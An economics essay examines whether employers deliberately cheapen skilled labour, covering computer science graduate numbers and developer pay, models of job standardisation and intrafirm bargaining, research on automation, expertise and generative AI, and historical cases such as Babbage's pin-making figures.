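The number of American graduates in computing more than doubled, from 51,696 in 2013–14 to 112,720 in 2022–23, according to National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Has Highest Increase in Bachelor's Earners*. The school campaign can explain only part of this increase. Code.org held its first Hour of Code, a free introductory lesson, in December 2013, so a twelve-year-old who took it then would have finished university in about 2023. Many of the earlier graduates had probably chosen computing because it paid well.

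Developers' pay didn't collapse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median for applications developers at $101,790 when Tarnoff was writing, and the median for applications and systems developers together at $107,510 in May 2019. Its *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* gives $135,980 for May 2025, about 2.7 times the median for all workers. The agency has redrawn its categories since 2019, so the comparison with that year is rough, but pay rose by about a quarter in six years. Consumer prices rose by about as much, so developers' real pay barely changed.

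The same figures show little sign of a growing lower tier. The worst-paid tenth of developers earned less than $64,240 in 2019 and less than $82,460 in 2025, and that threshold rose slightly more than the median did. But the figures exclude web developers, whom the agency counts separately and whom Thompson mainly had in mind.

Flat real pay is compatible with Tarnoff's argument and with its opposite. The number of developer jobs grew by roughly a fifth between 2019 and 2025, so demand was rising too. In the worked example, higher demand lifts the fee from 40 to 50 if nobody else can do the work. If enough newcomers arrived at the same time, the fee might stay at 40, and the existing workers would miss out on the extra 10. The extra graduates may well have held developers' pay down in this way, but working out by how much would require an estimate of what developers would have earned without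 them.

More recently the supply of students has started to shrink. The Computing Research Association found that the 83 university departments it followed awarded a record 32,266 computer science degrees in 2025, while the number of new students choosing the subject fell by 12.9%. According to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026), enrolment at the University of Tennessee rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then dropped to 555 in a year. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that hiring of entry-level developers has also slowed. Students seem to respond to their prospects, though with a delay of about four years, so companies can't rely on training to keep a skill plentiful once it stops paying.

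In *No, AI Isn't Killing Computer Science. It's Making It Essential*, Partovi defends the campaign he co-founded. He points out that computer science graduates have a higher median wage than graduates of any other subject, and says that a single high school course in the subject raises later earnings by 8%, whatever career a pupil chooses. If that is right, most of the benefit goes to people who never become programmers. But the median wage of graduates in work is weak evidence of how those still looking for a first job are doing.

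### What would show intent

*NYT Podcast On Job Market For Recent CS Grads* (theodp, 2025) reports Partovi's quarrel with the New York Times over those graduates. One reader commented that the technology companies had set out to suppress wages and that the programme was "working precisely as designed". The reader inferred a plan from its result, but graduates' prospects could have worsened for many other reasons, and a plan to cut wages could equally have failed because demand grew too fast.

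The best evidence would be a contemporary document in which a funder gave cheaper or more replaceable workers as a reason for the spending. Bill Gates's memo about Netscape was evidence of this kind for browsers. The material in Physics Today shows that the industry influenced what schools taught, but none of it mentions lower pay as an aim. Cook's remark about a skills deficit doesn't settle the matter either, because an employer would want more people to train as programmers whether it couldn't find enough of them at the present wage or thought that wage was too high.

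Spending can also be evidence of a motive if it makes sense only if the skill gets cheaper, as Microsoft's payments to AOL made sense only as a defence of Windows. For example, a company might choose a tool that needs less skill even though it costs more and works no better, or pay to train people in a skill that its customers hire for but it doesn't. The collusion that Dash recalled is stronger evidence than the coding lessons, because a firm that merely lacked programmers would have had little reason to suppress their pay. It shows that Apple and Google were willing to hold down their workers' wages, but not that they supported the lessons for the same reason.

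The donations to Code.org are too small to reveal the donors' motive. The 1.4 million developers in the 2019 figures together earned about $157 billion a year, so a 1% fall in their pay would have saved employers roughly $1.6 billion annually. The $60 million donated would have been a bargain for that saving, but it would also have been a modest price for good publicity, easier recruitment at existing wages, or a better position in the market for school computers and learning software, which analysts expected to reach $21 billion by 2020.

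## How can a simpler job raise output and lower pay?

An employer can make skill cheaper without training anyone, by redesigning a job so that almost anybody can do it well. Output may rise because the firm's method is better than most workers' own. Pay may fall because the firm loses little when a worker leaves. *The Commoditization of Labor* (Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2026) presents a model in which both can happen at once. Economists have mostly followed Adam Smith, who emphasised the extra output from simpler tasks, rather than Karl Marx, who emphasised the harm to workers' bargaining position.

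The three economists have ordinary service jobs in mind. Warehouse workers once had to remember where products were, but now they follow a handheld device. Fukui and colleagues quote a survey in which new warehouse staff needed two or three days of training, down from two or three weeks, after retailers introduced spoken picking instructions. When Steinsson worked at McDonald's in the 1990s, salting the hamburger was the only part of preparing a meal that took real skill or judgement. People still do this work, whereas in automation a machine takes over the task.

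### What standardising does to output

In the model, a job consists of many tasks, and the firm standardises a fraction *s* of them. The results of those tasks depend on the quality of the firm's method, *z*. The results of the others depend on how well the worker fits the job, *ω*. Coffee from an automatic machine is much the same whoever presses the button, but coffee that a barista makes by hand depends on the barista. The worker's output is:

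output = *z*ˢ × *ω*¹⁻ˢ

If *s* is 0, only the worker matters. If *s* is 1, everyone produces the same amount.

Suppose *z* is 4, one worker has an *ω* of 1 and another has an *ω* of 2.

| Share of tasks standardised | Output, *ω* = 1 | Output, *ω* = 2 | Better worker's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 41% |
| 0.63 | 2.39 | 3.10 | 29% |

Both workers produce more when the firm standardises further, but the weaker one gains about 20% and the better one only 9%. The firm now has less reason to hold out for the better worker.

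A firm with a poor method would lose by standardising. If *z* were 1, the better worker's output would fall from 1.41 to 1.29, because the firm's poor method would replace the worker's good judgement. Fukui and colleagues therefore find that only firms with good enough methods pay to standardise further, and that firms with the best methods standardise most.

All workers in the model are equally able before they look for a job. A worker may suit one employer badly and another well, and neither side knows until they meet. Nobody in the model has spent years learning a trade, so it is about the value of a good fit and applies less directly to a scarce qualification such as a radiographer's.

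### Why an easily filled job pays less

In the model, a job still exists after the worker leaves. If a cook quits, the restaurant still has the kitchen and can look for another cook.

Unemployed workers know what each firm offers and choose where to apply. A firm that offers more attracts more applicants and fills its vacancy sooner, but it keeps less of what the new worker produces. When an applicant and a firm meet, they learn the applicant's *ω*. The firm hires the applicant if their output would exceed the sum of two outside options, the value to the worker of continuing to look for work elsewhere and the value to the firm of keeping the job open for the next applicant.

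The two sides share whatever the worker produces beyond that sum. The worker's share depends on how strongly the number of unemployed workers affects the number of meetings, and Fukui and colleagues set it at one half, a standard value. Average pay at a firm is then:

pay = (output + worker's outside option − firm's outside option) / 2

Standardising raises the firm's outside option, because a firm with a very good method stops being selective about whom it hires, fills vacancies faster and so loses less when a job becomes vacant. The figures below are invented, but they satisfy the model's equations.

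| | Output per worker | Worker's outside option | Firm's outside option | Pay | Pay as share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50% |
| One firm improves its method | 110 | 20 | 24 | 53 | 48% |
| One firm standardises more tasks | 110 | 20 | 50 | 40 | 36% |
| Every firm standardises, all identical | 110 | 35 | 35 | 55 | 50% |

When one firm standardises, each worker produces 10 more and earns 10 less. The wage markdown, the gap between what a worker adds to the firm's revenue and what the firm pays them, therefore grows from 50 to 70.

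The last row shows why this doesn't happen if identical firms all standardise. A McDonald's manager can easily replace a cook, but the cook can just as easily go to Burger King. Both sides' outside options rise together, so workers keep the same share of output. Workers as a group lose part of their share only if firms differ. For example, the firms with the best methods might standardise most and fill their jobs fastest.

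### When pay falls and when it only lags

Pay falls if standardising raises output by too little to offset the loss of workers' influence on it. In the model, the part of a worker's pay above the outside option is proportional to (1 − *s*) × output per worker. When a firm raises *s* from 0.5 to 0.63, 1 − *s* falls from 0.5 to 0.37, so output per worker would have to rise by 35% to keep pay the same. A 20% rise in output would leave pay lower, while a 50% rise would increase pay, but by a smaller percentage than output.

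The simpler the job already is, the more output must grow to keep pay from falling. Raising *s* from 0.90 to 0.95 halves 1 − *s*, so output per worker would have to double to keep pay the same. Fukui and colleagues prove that, for firms with very good methods, further standardisation always raises output and lowers wages once *s* is high enough. But pay can't fall below the worker's outside option, because nobody would take the job for less.

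If a firm improves its method without standardising more tasks, pay always rises, because the firm gains more from filling its jobs quickly and so offers more to attract applicants. But pay rises by a smaller percentage than output, as in the table's second row. A growing gap between output and pay is therefore not enough to show that jobs have become simpler.

### Pay at the largest American firms

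Large firms have long paid more than small ones, but in the United States this premium has shrunk. Fukui and colleagues tested whether standardisation could explain the change. They started every firm with an *s* of 0.5 and chose other values so that the model matched the sizes of American firms in 1980 and the pay premium of the early 1980s. They then let firms pay to standardise further, setting the cost so that firms with at least 10,000 employees increased their share of employment by 4.3 percentage points, as they did between 1980 and 2023.

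In the resulting calculation, these very large firms raise *s* to about 0.63, while smaller firms barely change theirs. At the largest firms, output per worker rises by more than 25% and wages fall by about 8%. Their hiring costs fall by nearly 40% because they reject fewer applicants. The wage premium drops from a little over 50% to about 30%.

In the data, the premium fell from almost 60% in the 1980s to about 20% in the 2010s, so the model produces roughly half of the actual fall. That is a fair success, since Fukui and colleagues fitted the model to the premium's starting level but not to its decline. They also improved the best firms' methods in the model, without extra standardisation, until the largest firms grew by the same amount. The premium then rose, because firms had to offer higher wages to attract that many more workers.

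The pattern across industries also fits fairly well. In *Inequality and the disappearing large firm wage premium*, Bloom, Guvenen and colleagues found that the earnings gap between a firm of 10,000 employees and one of 100 fell from about 60% in 1980 to 25% in 2013. About 80% of the decline took place within industries. It was largest in retail, where chains have standardised a great deal, and there was no decline in manufacturing. Large firms were still hiring much the same kinds of worker, but paid them a smaller premium.

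Bloom and colleagues suggested outsourcing as another possible cause. If the most successful firms contract out their cleaning and catering, they employ fewer people, and the link between a firm's size and its pay gets weaker. They cite earlier research that found workers in business services lost 10–15% of their wages when employers outsourced their jobs. Wages could fall in this way even if the jobs stayed the same.

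Fukui and colleagues also looked at hiring costs. In surveys by an American association of personnel managers in 2022 and 2025, the typical cost of a hire at firms with more than 5,000 employees was about a third of the cost at firms with fewer than 100. Using government data, Fukui and colleagues estimate that a hire costs $71 in hotels and restaurants, $199 in retail and $732 in health care. One would expect low costs where almost any applicant will do, but a large firm can also spread the cost of its recruiters and advertisements over many hires. The surveys also covered only the association's members.

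### Few employers or replaceable workers?

Economists usually explain wage markdowns by the worker's lack of alternatives. If a town has one hospital, a nurse who dislikes the pay must move or accept it. Even where there are several employers, a nurse may prefer one because it is close to home, and that employer can then pay a little less. The usual formula is:

(output − pay) / pay = 1 / *e*

Here *e* measures how strongly the supply of workers responds to pay. If output is 100 and *e* is 4, pay is 80. Fukui and colleagues get almost the same formula, but they first subtract the value of the firm's outside option from output. If that option is worth 20 and *e* is still 4, pay falls to 64, even though workers have just as many employers to choose from.

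The two explanations lead to different predictions about recent American history. National chains have grown by opening branches in more towns, which increased competition for workers in many local labour markets. If markdowns came mainly from a shortage of employers, they should have shrunk. One detailed model of that kind implied that workers' share of income should have risen by 4 percentage points.

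The evidence suggests that markdowns grew instead. Ren and Zhang (2025), in *Price Markups or Wage Markdowns?*, estimate from US census data that the overall wage markdown nearly doubled while firms' margins over cost stayed stable. Kirov and Traina (2022), in *Labor Market Power and Technological Change in US Manufacturing*, found from data on individual factories that workers were paid about as much as they added to revenue in 1972, but only half of what they added by 2014. The change was strongly associated with the use of information technology and unrelated to declines in the number of local employers.

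This is evidence against a shortage of employers as the main cause, but it doesn't show that simpler jobs were responsible. Kirov and Traina found that the gap widened because workers' output grew faster, not because wages stagnated. The large-firm premium in manufacturing didn't shrink either. Both facts are more consistent with firms improving their methods than with firms making workers easier to replace. Standardisation is a more plausible explanation in retail, where productivity grew strongly and wages did not.

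The two sources of employer power can also combine. A warehouse that is the only large employer in its area and can train a new picker in two days can easily replace its workers, who have few good alternatives to working there.

### Kim's objections

At a conference in May 2026, the economist Seula Kim raised several doubts about the model. In her slides, Kim (2026), *Discussion of "The Commoditization of Labor"*, she first questions the assumption that jobs outlast workers. Fukui and colleagues show in an appendix how much their results depend on this assumption. There they assume instead that a vacant job disappears at once, so the firm has no outside option and hires anyone who can produce more than the worker's own outside option. Standardising then lowers both output per worker and pay, but workers get a larger share of output. With the values from the main calculation, raising *s* from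 0.5 to 0.63 increases their share from about 63% to 72%.

The assumption seems reasonable for a supermarket checkout, which exists no matter who operates it, but less convincing for a job that a company creates around a particular engineer. The result also requires that new jobs be expensive to create. If anyone could cheaply open another restaurant, new owners would keep doing so until an unfilled job was worth nothing. Existing restaurants would lose their advantage, as the hotel in the island example would if other hotels opened.

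Kim also points out that workers in the model don't quit for better jobs or learn anything at work. A quarter of them leave each year, however much they earn. In practice lower pay may cause more people to leave, and the firm has to find and train their replacements. Standardising might then make each vacancy easier to fill but create more vacancies. This may not matter much where training takes two days, as in the warehouses, but it could matter a lot in a job that is simple in most respects yet takes months to learn.

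The most serious gap is that nobody has measured *s*. Fukui and colleagues infer its rise from the growth of large firms, and Kim notes that other changes could have reduced the wage premium. Large firms might have offered better working conditions instead of higher pay, or found better ways to monitor staff. She suggests using data on the tasks in each occupation to check whether wage markdowns rose most where work became most standardised. Researchers have since looked for the same effect from generative AI on Upwork, a website for freelancers.

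Kim also asks whether the premium fell most for less skilled workers, as we would expect if their jobs were the easiest to simplify. Bloom, Guvenen and colleagues (2018) reported in *The Large Firm Pay Premium Redux* that the fall appeared to affect lower-paid and less educated workers in particular. This supports the model only weakly, because firms also tend to outsource low-paid work.

Kim leaves open whether standardisation makes people better off. It raises output and makes jobs easier to find. In the model, an applicant can expect to gain more on average from meeting a highly standardised firm than a less standardised one, because the better chance of getting the job outweighs the lower wage. But someone who already has a job there earns less. Kim adds that simple jobs may teach people little and hold back their careers. The model leaves out this effect because its workers don't learn.

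### Would a firm choose a worse method to cut pay?

Fukui and colleagues' proofs imply that a firm in their model gains from standardising jobs only if output per worker would rise even with the same hiring standard. The firm gets a fixed share of the surplus from each hire, so it wants that surplus to be as large as possible and has no reason to simplify jobs only to weaken workers. Lower pay is a by-product of adopting a more productive method.

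Stole and Zwiebel (1996), in *Organizational Design and Technology Choice under Intrafirm Bargaining*, described firms with a different incentive. They assumed that contracts can't bind employees to stay, so any worker can ask the firm for more pay before production starts. If they can't agree, the worker leaves, and the firm must produce with its remaining workers because training a replacement would take too long. A worker's bargaining power therefore depends on how much worse the firm would do without them.

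*Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts* (Stole and Zwiebel, 1993), an earlier version, gives an example. One worker produces 6, a second adds only 1, and either could earn 2 elsewhere. A firm that could hire at a fixed wage of 2 would hire one worker and make a profit of 4. If the worker can bargain, the worker and the firm split the surplus of 4 equally, so the wage is 4 and the profit is 2.

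Now suppose the firm hires both workers at a wage *w*. If one left, the firm would lose 1 of output and save *w*, but have to raise the other worker's wage to 4. Its total loss would be 1 − *w* + (4 − *w*), or 5 − 2*w*. The worker would lose *w* − 2 by leaving. Splitting the difference makes these losses equal, so *w* and the firm's profit are both about 2.33. The firm gains by hiring the second worker, even though that worker adds less output than the outside wage, because the first can then no longer bargain for a wage of 4.

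The same reasoning affects the choice of technology. Stole and Zwiebel proved that a bargaining firm's profit equals the average of what it would earn at each level of staffing, from nobody up to its full workforce, if it paid only the outside wage. It therefore prefers methods that still work well when people are missing. Adapting one of their examples, suppose two workers could earn nothing elsewhere, and the firm can choose between these methods:

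| | One worker produces | Two workers produce | Firm's profit | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method that needs both workers | 2 | 6 | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| Method that works with one | 4 | 5 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The firm chooses the second method, although it produces less. Pay falls by more than output does, and the firm keeps the difference.

If the firm expected always to be fully staffed, choosing the second method would be evidence that it intended to lower pay, because the method would have no other advantage. But managers might also choose it to keep the firm running when someone is ill, and an outsider could hardly tell the two motives apart.

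Stole and Zwiebel had in mind small firms, or important employees such as managers and key engineers, whom a firm can't quickly replace from outside. A firm in their model protects itself by needing each person less. A burger chain doesn't have to protect itself by keeping spare cooks or accepting a less productive kitchen, because it can replace a cook within days.

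## When does automation cheapen expertise, and when does it make it scarcer?

Automation cheapens a skill when machines take over the hardest part of a job, because more people can then do the rest. When machines take over the easy parts, the people who can do the hard parts get more done and usually earn more. Autor and Thompson make this argument in *Expertise* (2025) and test it on about four decades of American data. In Fukui and colleagues' model, a simpler job pays less because the employer loses less if the worker leaves. Autor and Thompson instead assume that employers compete freely for staff, so nobody bargains, and pay falls only because more people can do the job.

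### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Expertise is skill or knowledge that a valuable task requires and that few people have. *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (Autor and Thompson, 2024) compares American crossing guards, who earn a median of $36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn a median of $137,380. Both prevent fatal collisions, but most adults could quickly learn to guard a crossing, while very few could direct aircraft.

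The model ranks tasks from easy to hard, and anyone who can do a hard task can also do all the easier ones. Each worker in an occupation has to do every task that machines don't, so only people who can do the hardest remaining task qualify. The same task can be hard for one occupation and easy for another. Proofreading, for example, is expert work for an editorial assistant but a minor chore for a professor.

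Suppose an island's boats need regular inspections. An inspector washes the hull, fills in the records, tests the engine and judges whether any cracks are dangerous. Each task takes two hours, so an inspector finishes one boat in an eight-hour day. Only ten people can judge cracks. Another twenty can do the other three tasks, and they currently earn 120 a day as mechanics. An inspection costs 300, and boat owners buy four times as many each time the price halves. The machines in the table cost nothing to use.

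| | Inspectors | Inspections a day | Price of an inspection | Inspector's daily pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 10 | 10 | 300 | 300 |
| Machine washes the hull | 10 | 13.3 | 260 | 346 |
| Machine judges the cracks | 30 | 40 | 150 | 200 |

Both machines save two hours. With the washing machine, the ten inspectors handle a third more boats, and the price falls too little to offset this, so they earn more. They would earn the same 346 with the crack scanner if a licensing rule kept everyone else out. Without such a rule, all twenty mechanics become inspectors, and pay falls to 200. The original ten inspectors each lose 100 a day, while the mechanics each gain 80.

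In the example, the washing machine doesn't reduce the number of inspectors. In the formal model, automating easy tasks likewise leaves employment in an expert occupation unchanged, and that employment falls only relative to occupations that have just opened up. Outside the model, jobs might disappear outright if some workers had been relying on the easier tasks.

The full model covers a whole economy in which machines gradually take over harder tasks. Each advance increases total output and raises pay in the occupations that still need experts, but cuts pay in the one that has just stopped needing them.

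### Two kinds of clerk

Autor and Thompson's main example is two office jobs that computers changed a great deal. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements. Inventory clerks checked stock, kept records and worked out prices. Both jobs involved many routine tasks, which follow explicit rules and so suit a computer, but their histories were very different.

| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
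|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

These wages are adjusted for inflation. Software took over accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them with problems that needed specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks lost their more demanding tasks, such as pricing, and kept the counting, weighing and stocking.

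Other explanations fit less well. The growth of warehousing probably created many of the inventory jobs, but higher demand alone should have raised pay. Autor and Thompson concede that accounting clerks may have lost jobs because firms needed only so much bookkeeping, but that alone would not explain their higher pay. Average pay might still have risen if the clerks who left were less skilled.

### Measuring expertise by its vocabulary

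Autor and Thompson needed a way to score expertise in more than two occupations without deciding for themselves which tasks were hard, so they used the words in official job descriptions. A word suggests expertise if it is rare in general reading and usually belongs to one subject. "Elasticity" fits, because a reader who meets it is probably reading about economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in writing about many subjects, including law, medicine and literature, so it is a weak sign of any particular expertise. The word frequencies come from a guide for teachers, based on texts that American schoolchildren and students read.

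A task's score is the average for its words, and an occupation's score is the average for its tasks. One odd result is that senior managers score low relative to their pay, because their job descriptions use vague phrases such as "improve efficiency".

Autor and Thompson compared task descriptions for 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018, using software that matches sentences by meaning, to find which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained. They then compared these changes with pay and employment between 1980 and 2018.

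Occupations that required one standard deviation more expertise, somewhat less than the gap between proofreaders and electricians, paid on average about 16% more in 1980 and 31% more in 2018. Among occupations with similarly educated workers, the differences were about 14% and 17%.

Changes over time also fit the argument. If an occupation's expertise score rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, its pay typically grew by about 2% more than it otherwise would have, and its employment by about 5% less. By contrast, occupations that gained tasks tended to gain both jobs and pay, because there was more work to do. So when pay and employment move in opposite directions, as they did for the clerks, the cause is more likely to be a change in who qualifies than a change in demand. But changes in expertise explain only a small part of the differences in pay growth between occupations.

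Changes in pay might also change an occupation's tasks, so Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's 1977 score would change if all its routine tasks disappeared. Pay later fell relative to other occupations where the routine tasks had been the hard ones, and rose where they had been the easy ones. This helps explain why computers reduced employment in routine work without consistently reducing its pay.

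This test's evidence on employment is weaker. The predicted pattern is clear only after excluding four occupations that nearly collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. The model assumes that every job keeps some tasks that machines can't do, but these jobs may have kept very few. The data also can't show how much of the change in pay came from the same people earning different amounts and how much came from different people doing the work.

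A job can go through both kinds of change. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay on AI, Autor and Thompson describe how inventory systems at Amazon took most of the thinking out of warehouse work. Amazon is now trying to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots, and the jobs that remain could become more technical and better paid. But the people who lose the old jobs may not get the new ones. Autor and Thompson point out that factory workers displaced by automation rarely became programmers.

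### How generative AI could open up occupations

*Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) applies the framework to AI systems that write text and code. It adds another way for a job to become easier: a worker still does a task but needs less training because AI helps. A nurse practitioner might carry out parts of a diagnosis that once required a doctor, and a paralegal might draft documents that once required a lawyer.

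AI also makes workers more productive, which raises demand for them if customers respond strongly to lower prices. Hosseini and Lichtinger call the contest between the two effects a race between productivity and scarcity. For small changes, their result is roughly:

change in pay = [(*σ* − 1) × productivity gain − newcomers] / (*σ* + *ε*)

Newcomers are people who enter the occupation because AI has lowered its requirements, measured as a share of existing workers. *σ* measures how strongly demand for the occupation's output responds to its price, and *ε* how strongly the supply of workers responds to pay. Hosseini and Lichtinger set *σ* at 5. At that value, if AI makes an occupation 17% more productive, its pay rises unless newcomers exceed 4 × 17%, or 68%, of existing workers.

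The estimate of the number of potential newcomers uses 19,265 task descriptions from 923 American occupations. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, rated how much expertise each task needs with and without a capable AI assistant. The estimate excludes the 21% of tasks that AI could do almost entirely by itself, and converts the ratings into months of training. Of the tasks in the second-highest category of expertise, 79% dropped by one category with AI's help.

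Hosseini and Lichtinger then counted how many workers would meet each occupation's lower requirement, assuming that people's present jobs reflect what they can do. On average, an occupation opened up to a further 11% of the workforce, though many of those workers would prefer a different job. To estimate the effect on productivity, they used earlier ratings of which tasks AI could speed up, which imply an average time saving of 17%.

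Most studies use AI exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks an AI system could do or substantially speed up. Exposure doesn't distinguish hard tasks from easy ones. University teaching assistants and aerospace engineers have about the same share of tasks that AI could do, but AI opens the assistants' job to nearly 30% more of the workforce and the engineers' job to almost nobody new. AI can mark work and prepare course material, which are among the assistants' harder tasks. For the engineers, it mostly takes over paperwork, so their remaining tasks are harder on average. Few other workers come close to having the training those tasks require, even with AI's help.

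When lower entry requirements are the only change, pay rises in the worst-paid occupations because some of their workers leave for better jobs. Pay falls in the middle and upper middle, where many newcomers can now compete. It hardly changes in the very best-paid occupations, since few people are close to qualifying. Productivity gains, by contrast, are larger in better-paid occupations.

Before AI, pay at the 90th percentile is about 3.2 times pay at the 10th, using each occupation's average wage. Lower entry requirements alone would reduce this ratio to 2.9, and productivity gains alone would raise it to 3.9. With both, it would be about 3.5, so inequality between occupations would rise.

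These figures depend heavily on a language model's estimates of how much AI helps, which are hard to check. They also leave out new tasks and the possibility that firms replace workers with AI. When Hosseini and Lichtinger add replacement, it can widen or narrow inequality, depending on values that nobody has measured well.

Early evidence from job adverts gives the framework some support. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* describes research by Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey on adverts in 39 countries before and after the release of ChatGPT. Adverts fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations where AI could do many of the tasks, but pay rose where it took over the less skilled tasks. Hosseini and Lichtinger add that advertised pay did not rise where automation lowered the expertise required. A clear fall in pay there would have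 been stronger evidence. Jobs of this second kind may be more common, since the consultancy PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) finds that AI takes on the complex work in 52% of advertised jobs and the basic work in 22%.

### Why most workers might still gain

Several experiments have found that AI helps weaker workers most. In one, the quality of consultants' work improved by about 43% among those who started in the bottom half, and by 17% among the rest. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, warns against drawing conclusions about inequality in general from such results. Everyone in the experiments did the same task, whereas in a law firm a junior drafts memos and a partner looks after clients. The experiments also couldn't show an employer deciding not to hire the junior.

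Althoff and Reichardt (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, using a model that does let people change jobs. Workers in the model have manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal skills. Each year from age 25 to 64, they choose an occupation based on its pay and what they would learn in it. They learn by doing tasks somewhat beyond their present ability. Althoff and Reichardt estimated the model using a survey that has followed the careers of a group of Americans since 1979, and used language models to judge what AI could do.

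In this model, AI can make all workers faster at a task, do the task itself, or simplify it so that it needs less skill. If AI progresses at a moderate pace, average wages eventually rise by 28%, and the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th falls by 24%. The gains are largest for the lowest-paid workers and close to zero for the top 1%.

AI raises average wages and reduces inequality through different effects. Making workers faster adds about 22% to average wages and automation adds about 8%, while simplifying tasks lowers them by about 3%. Simplified tasks raise output today, but people who do them learn less and so become less skilled over their careers. Inequality falls because simplification lets less skilled workers do better in their present jobs and compete for jobs that were previously out of reach. Without it, inequality would rise slightly. Making skill cheap in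 this way therefore mainly redistributes pay among workers.

Job adverts suggest that some jobs are already becoming simpler. Since 2022, adverts have used fewer specialist words in the occupations that Althoff and Reichardt expected AI to simplify most, with no such trend before. But some recruiters have probably started writing adverts with AI, which could change the vocabulary even if the jobs stayed the same.

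The boat inspection example shows that a skill can stop earning extra pay while most workers gain. Before the scanner, judging cracks earned an inspector 180 a day more than a mechanic's wage. Afterwards it earns nothing extra, and the average inspector's pay falls from 300 to 200. But twenty of the thirty people now doing the job earn more than before, and the thirty together earn 6,000 a day instead of 5,400. Boat owners also pay half as much for each inspection.

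Radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, may be a milder case. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. By 2024 their number had grown by 23%, compared with about 10% for all workers. Their pay had grown by 30%, compared with 37% for all workers. Althoff and Reichardt attribute this kind of pattern to simplification, although demand for scans could have grown for many other reasons.

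The three studies are therefore compatible on the main point. Autor and Thompson compare occupations, so an occupation's pay can fall relative to others while workers in general do better. But Hosseini and Lichtinger expect AI to widen the gaps between occupations, and Althoff and Reichardt expect it to narrow them. One reason is probably the value of *σ*, which Althoff and Reichardt set at 1.57, the midpoint of two published estimates. At that value, the formula above implies that newcomers equal to only 10% of an occupation's workers cancel out a 17% productivity gain. The studies also differ on who becomes more productive, since Althoff and Reichardt find similar gains across the pay scale.

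### Who still loses

In the moderate scenario, AI leaves almost all current workers in Althoff and Reichardt's model better off, typically by the equivalent of a permanent pay rise of 15% to 45%. The effects vary most among older workers, some of whom have spent decades on skills that AI makes less valuable and have little time to learn others. Verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and mathematical skills keep their value best. Degrees in law, political science and philosophy lose value relative to engineering degrees.

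These gains depend on workers changing occupation, and some occupations lose more than half their workers. AI could do all twelve of a telemarketer's tasks, for example. In the model, telemarketers who switch occupation bear a cost equivalent to 29% of a year's pay, but there is no unemployment, so they start their new jobs straight away. Real telemarketers might spend months looking for work and then have to accept lower pay than the model predicts.

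Hosseini and Lichtinger also build a second version of their model that accounts for how long it takes to retrain for each new occupation, since a nurse can retrain as a doctor more easily than as a lawyer. In this version, AI cuts the average retraining time from 1.15 years to 0.89. Easier switching eventually reduces inequality between occupations by about 9%, but only about 80% of that reduction happens within nine years.

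The average wage gain also depends on AI being cheap to adopt. Althoff and Reichardt estimate from current use that the time, training and reorganisation needed to adopt it cost about a quarter of a worker's output, and slightly more for those who learn slowly. With these costs included, average wages rise by only 0.3%, while the ratio of high to low pay still falls by 15%, so some better-paid workers must earn less than they did before AI. The costs will probably fall as the technology matures, but on these estimates the narrowing of pay is much more certain than the general rise.

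Neither model includes a firm that chooses which skills to make cheap, and both take as given what AI can do to each task. Althoff and Reichardt suggest that later research could ask whether inventors aim simplifying tools at skills in short supply. Inventors would have good reason to, since the scarcest skills cost customers the most, but they could have that reason without wanting to lower anyone's pay.

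## What happened to earlier skilled trades?

Employers have often simplified skilled work or made workers easier to replace, but pay hasn't always fallen as a result. In the nineteenth century, factories broke up craftsmen's jobs and gave most of the work to people with little training. From the 1950s, programmed machine tools took over part of the machinist's job, though using them often still required a machinist's knowledge. After about 1970, American pharmacists became close substitutes for one another, yet their pay rose faster than that of most other professions.

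| | Artisans | Machinists | Pharmacists |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Factories divided the work and used powered machines | Programs guided the machine tools | Ready-made medicines, shared records and chain stores |
| Who chose it | Factory owners and managers | The US Air Force and MIT, then manufacturers | Drug makers, retailers and insurers |
| Pay | Low for factory hands, and many crafts lost their value | Unclear | Rose compared with other professions |
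| Jobs | Fewer artisans, more operatives and office staff | Fewer production jobs where the tools spread most | Demand grew faster than the supply of graduates |
| Signs of intent | Employers openly sought cheaper labour | Managers disliked a method that still needed machinists | None that concern pharmacists' pay |

### Babbage's pins

The English mathematician Charles Babbage toured factories and in 1832 published what he had learned. Adam Smith had argued that dividing a job among several people raises output because each worker gets quicker at one task, nobody loses time switching tasks, and the division leads to the invention of labour-saving machines. Babbage thought Smith had missed the most important advantage, which is that an employer who divides the work can buy exactly as much skill as each step needs. If one person does everything, that person must be skilled enough for the hardest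 step, and the employer pays the skilled rate even for the easy steps.

Babbage used Smith's example of pin-making. Four men, four women and two children shared the work, and making a pound of pins (5,546) took a little over seven and a half hours of labour.

| Step | Workers | Minutes per pound of pins | Daily earnings, in pence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing the wire | Man | 22 | 39 |
| Straightening the wire | Woman and girl | 18 each | 12 and 6 |
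| Sharpening the points | Man | 18 | 63 |
| Making the heads | Man and boy | 2 each | 64½ and 4½ |
| Fixing the heads | Woman | 240 | 15 |
| Tinning the pins | Man and woman | 6 each | 72 and 36 |
| Putting the pins in paper | Woman | 128 | 18 |

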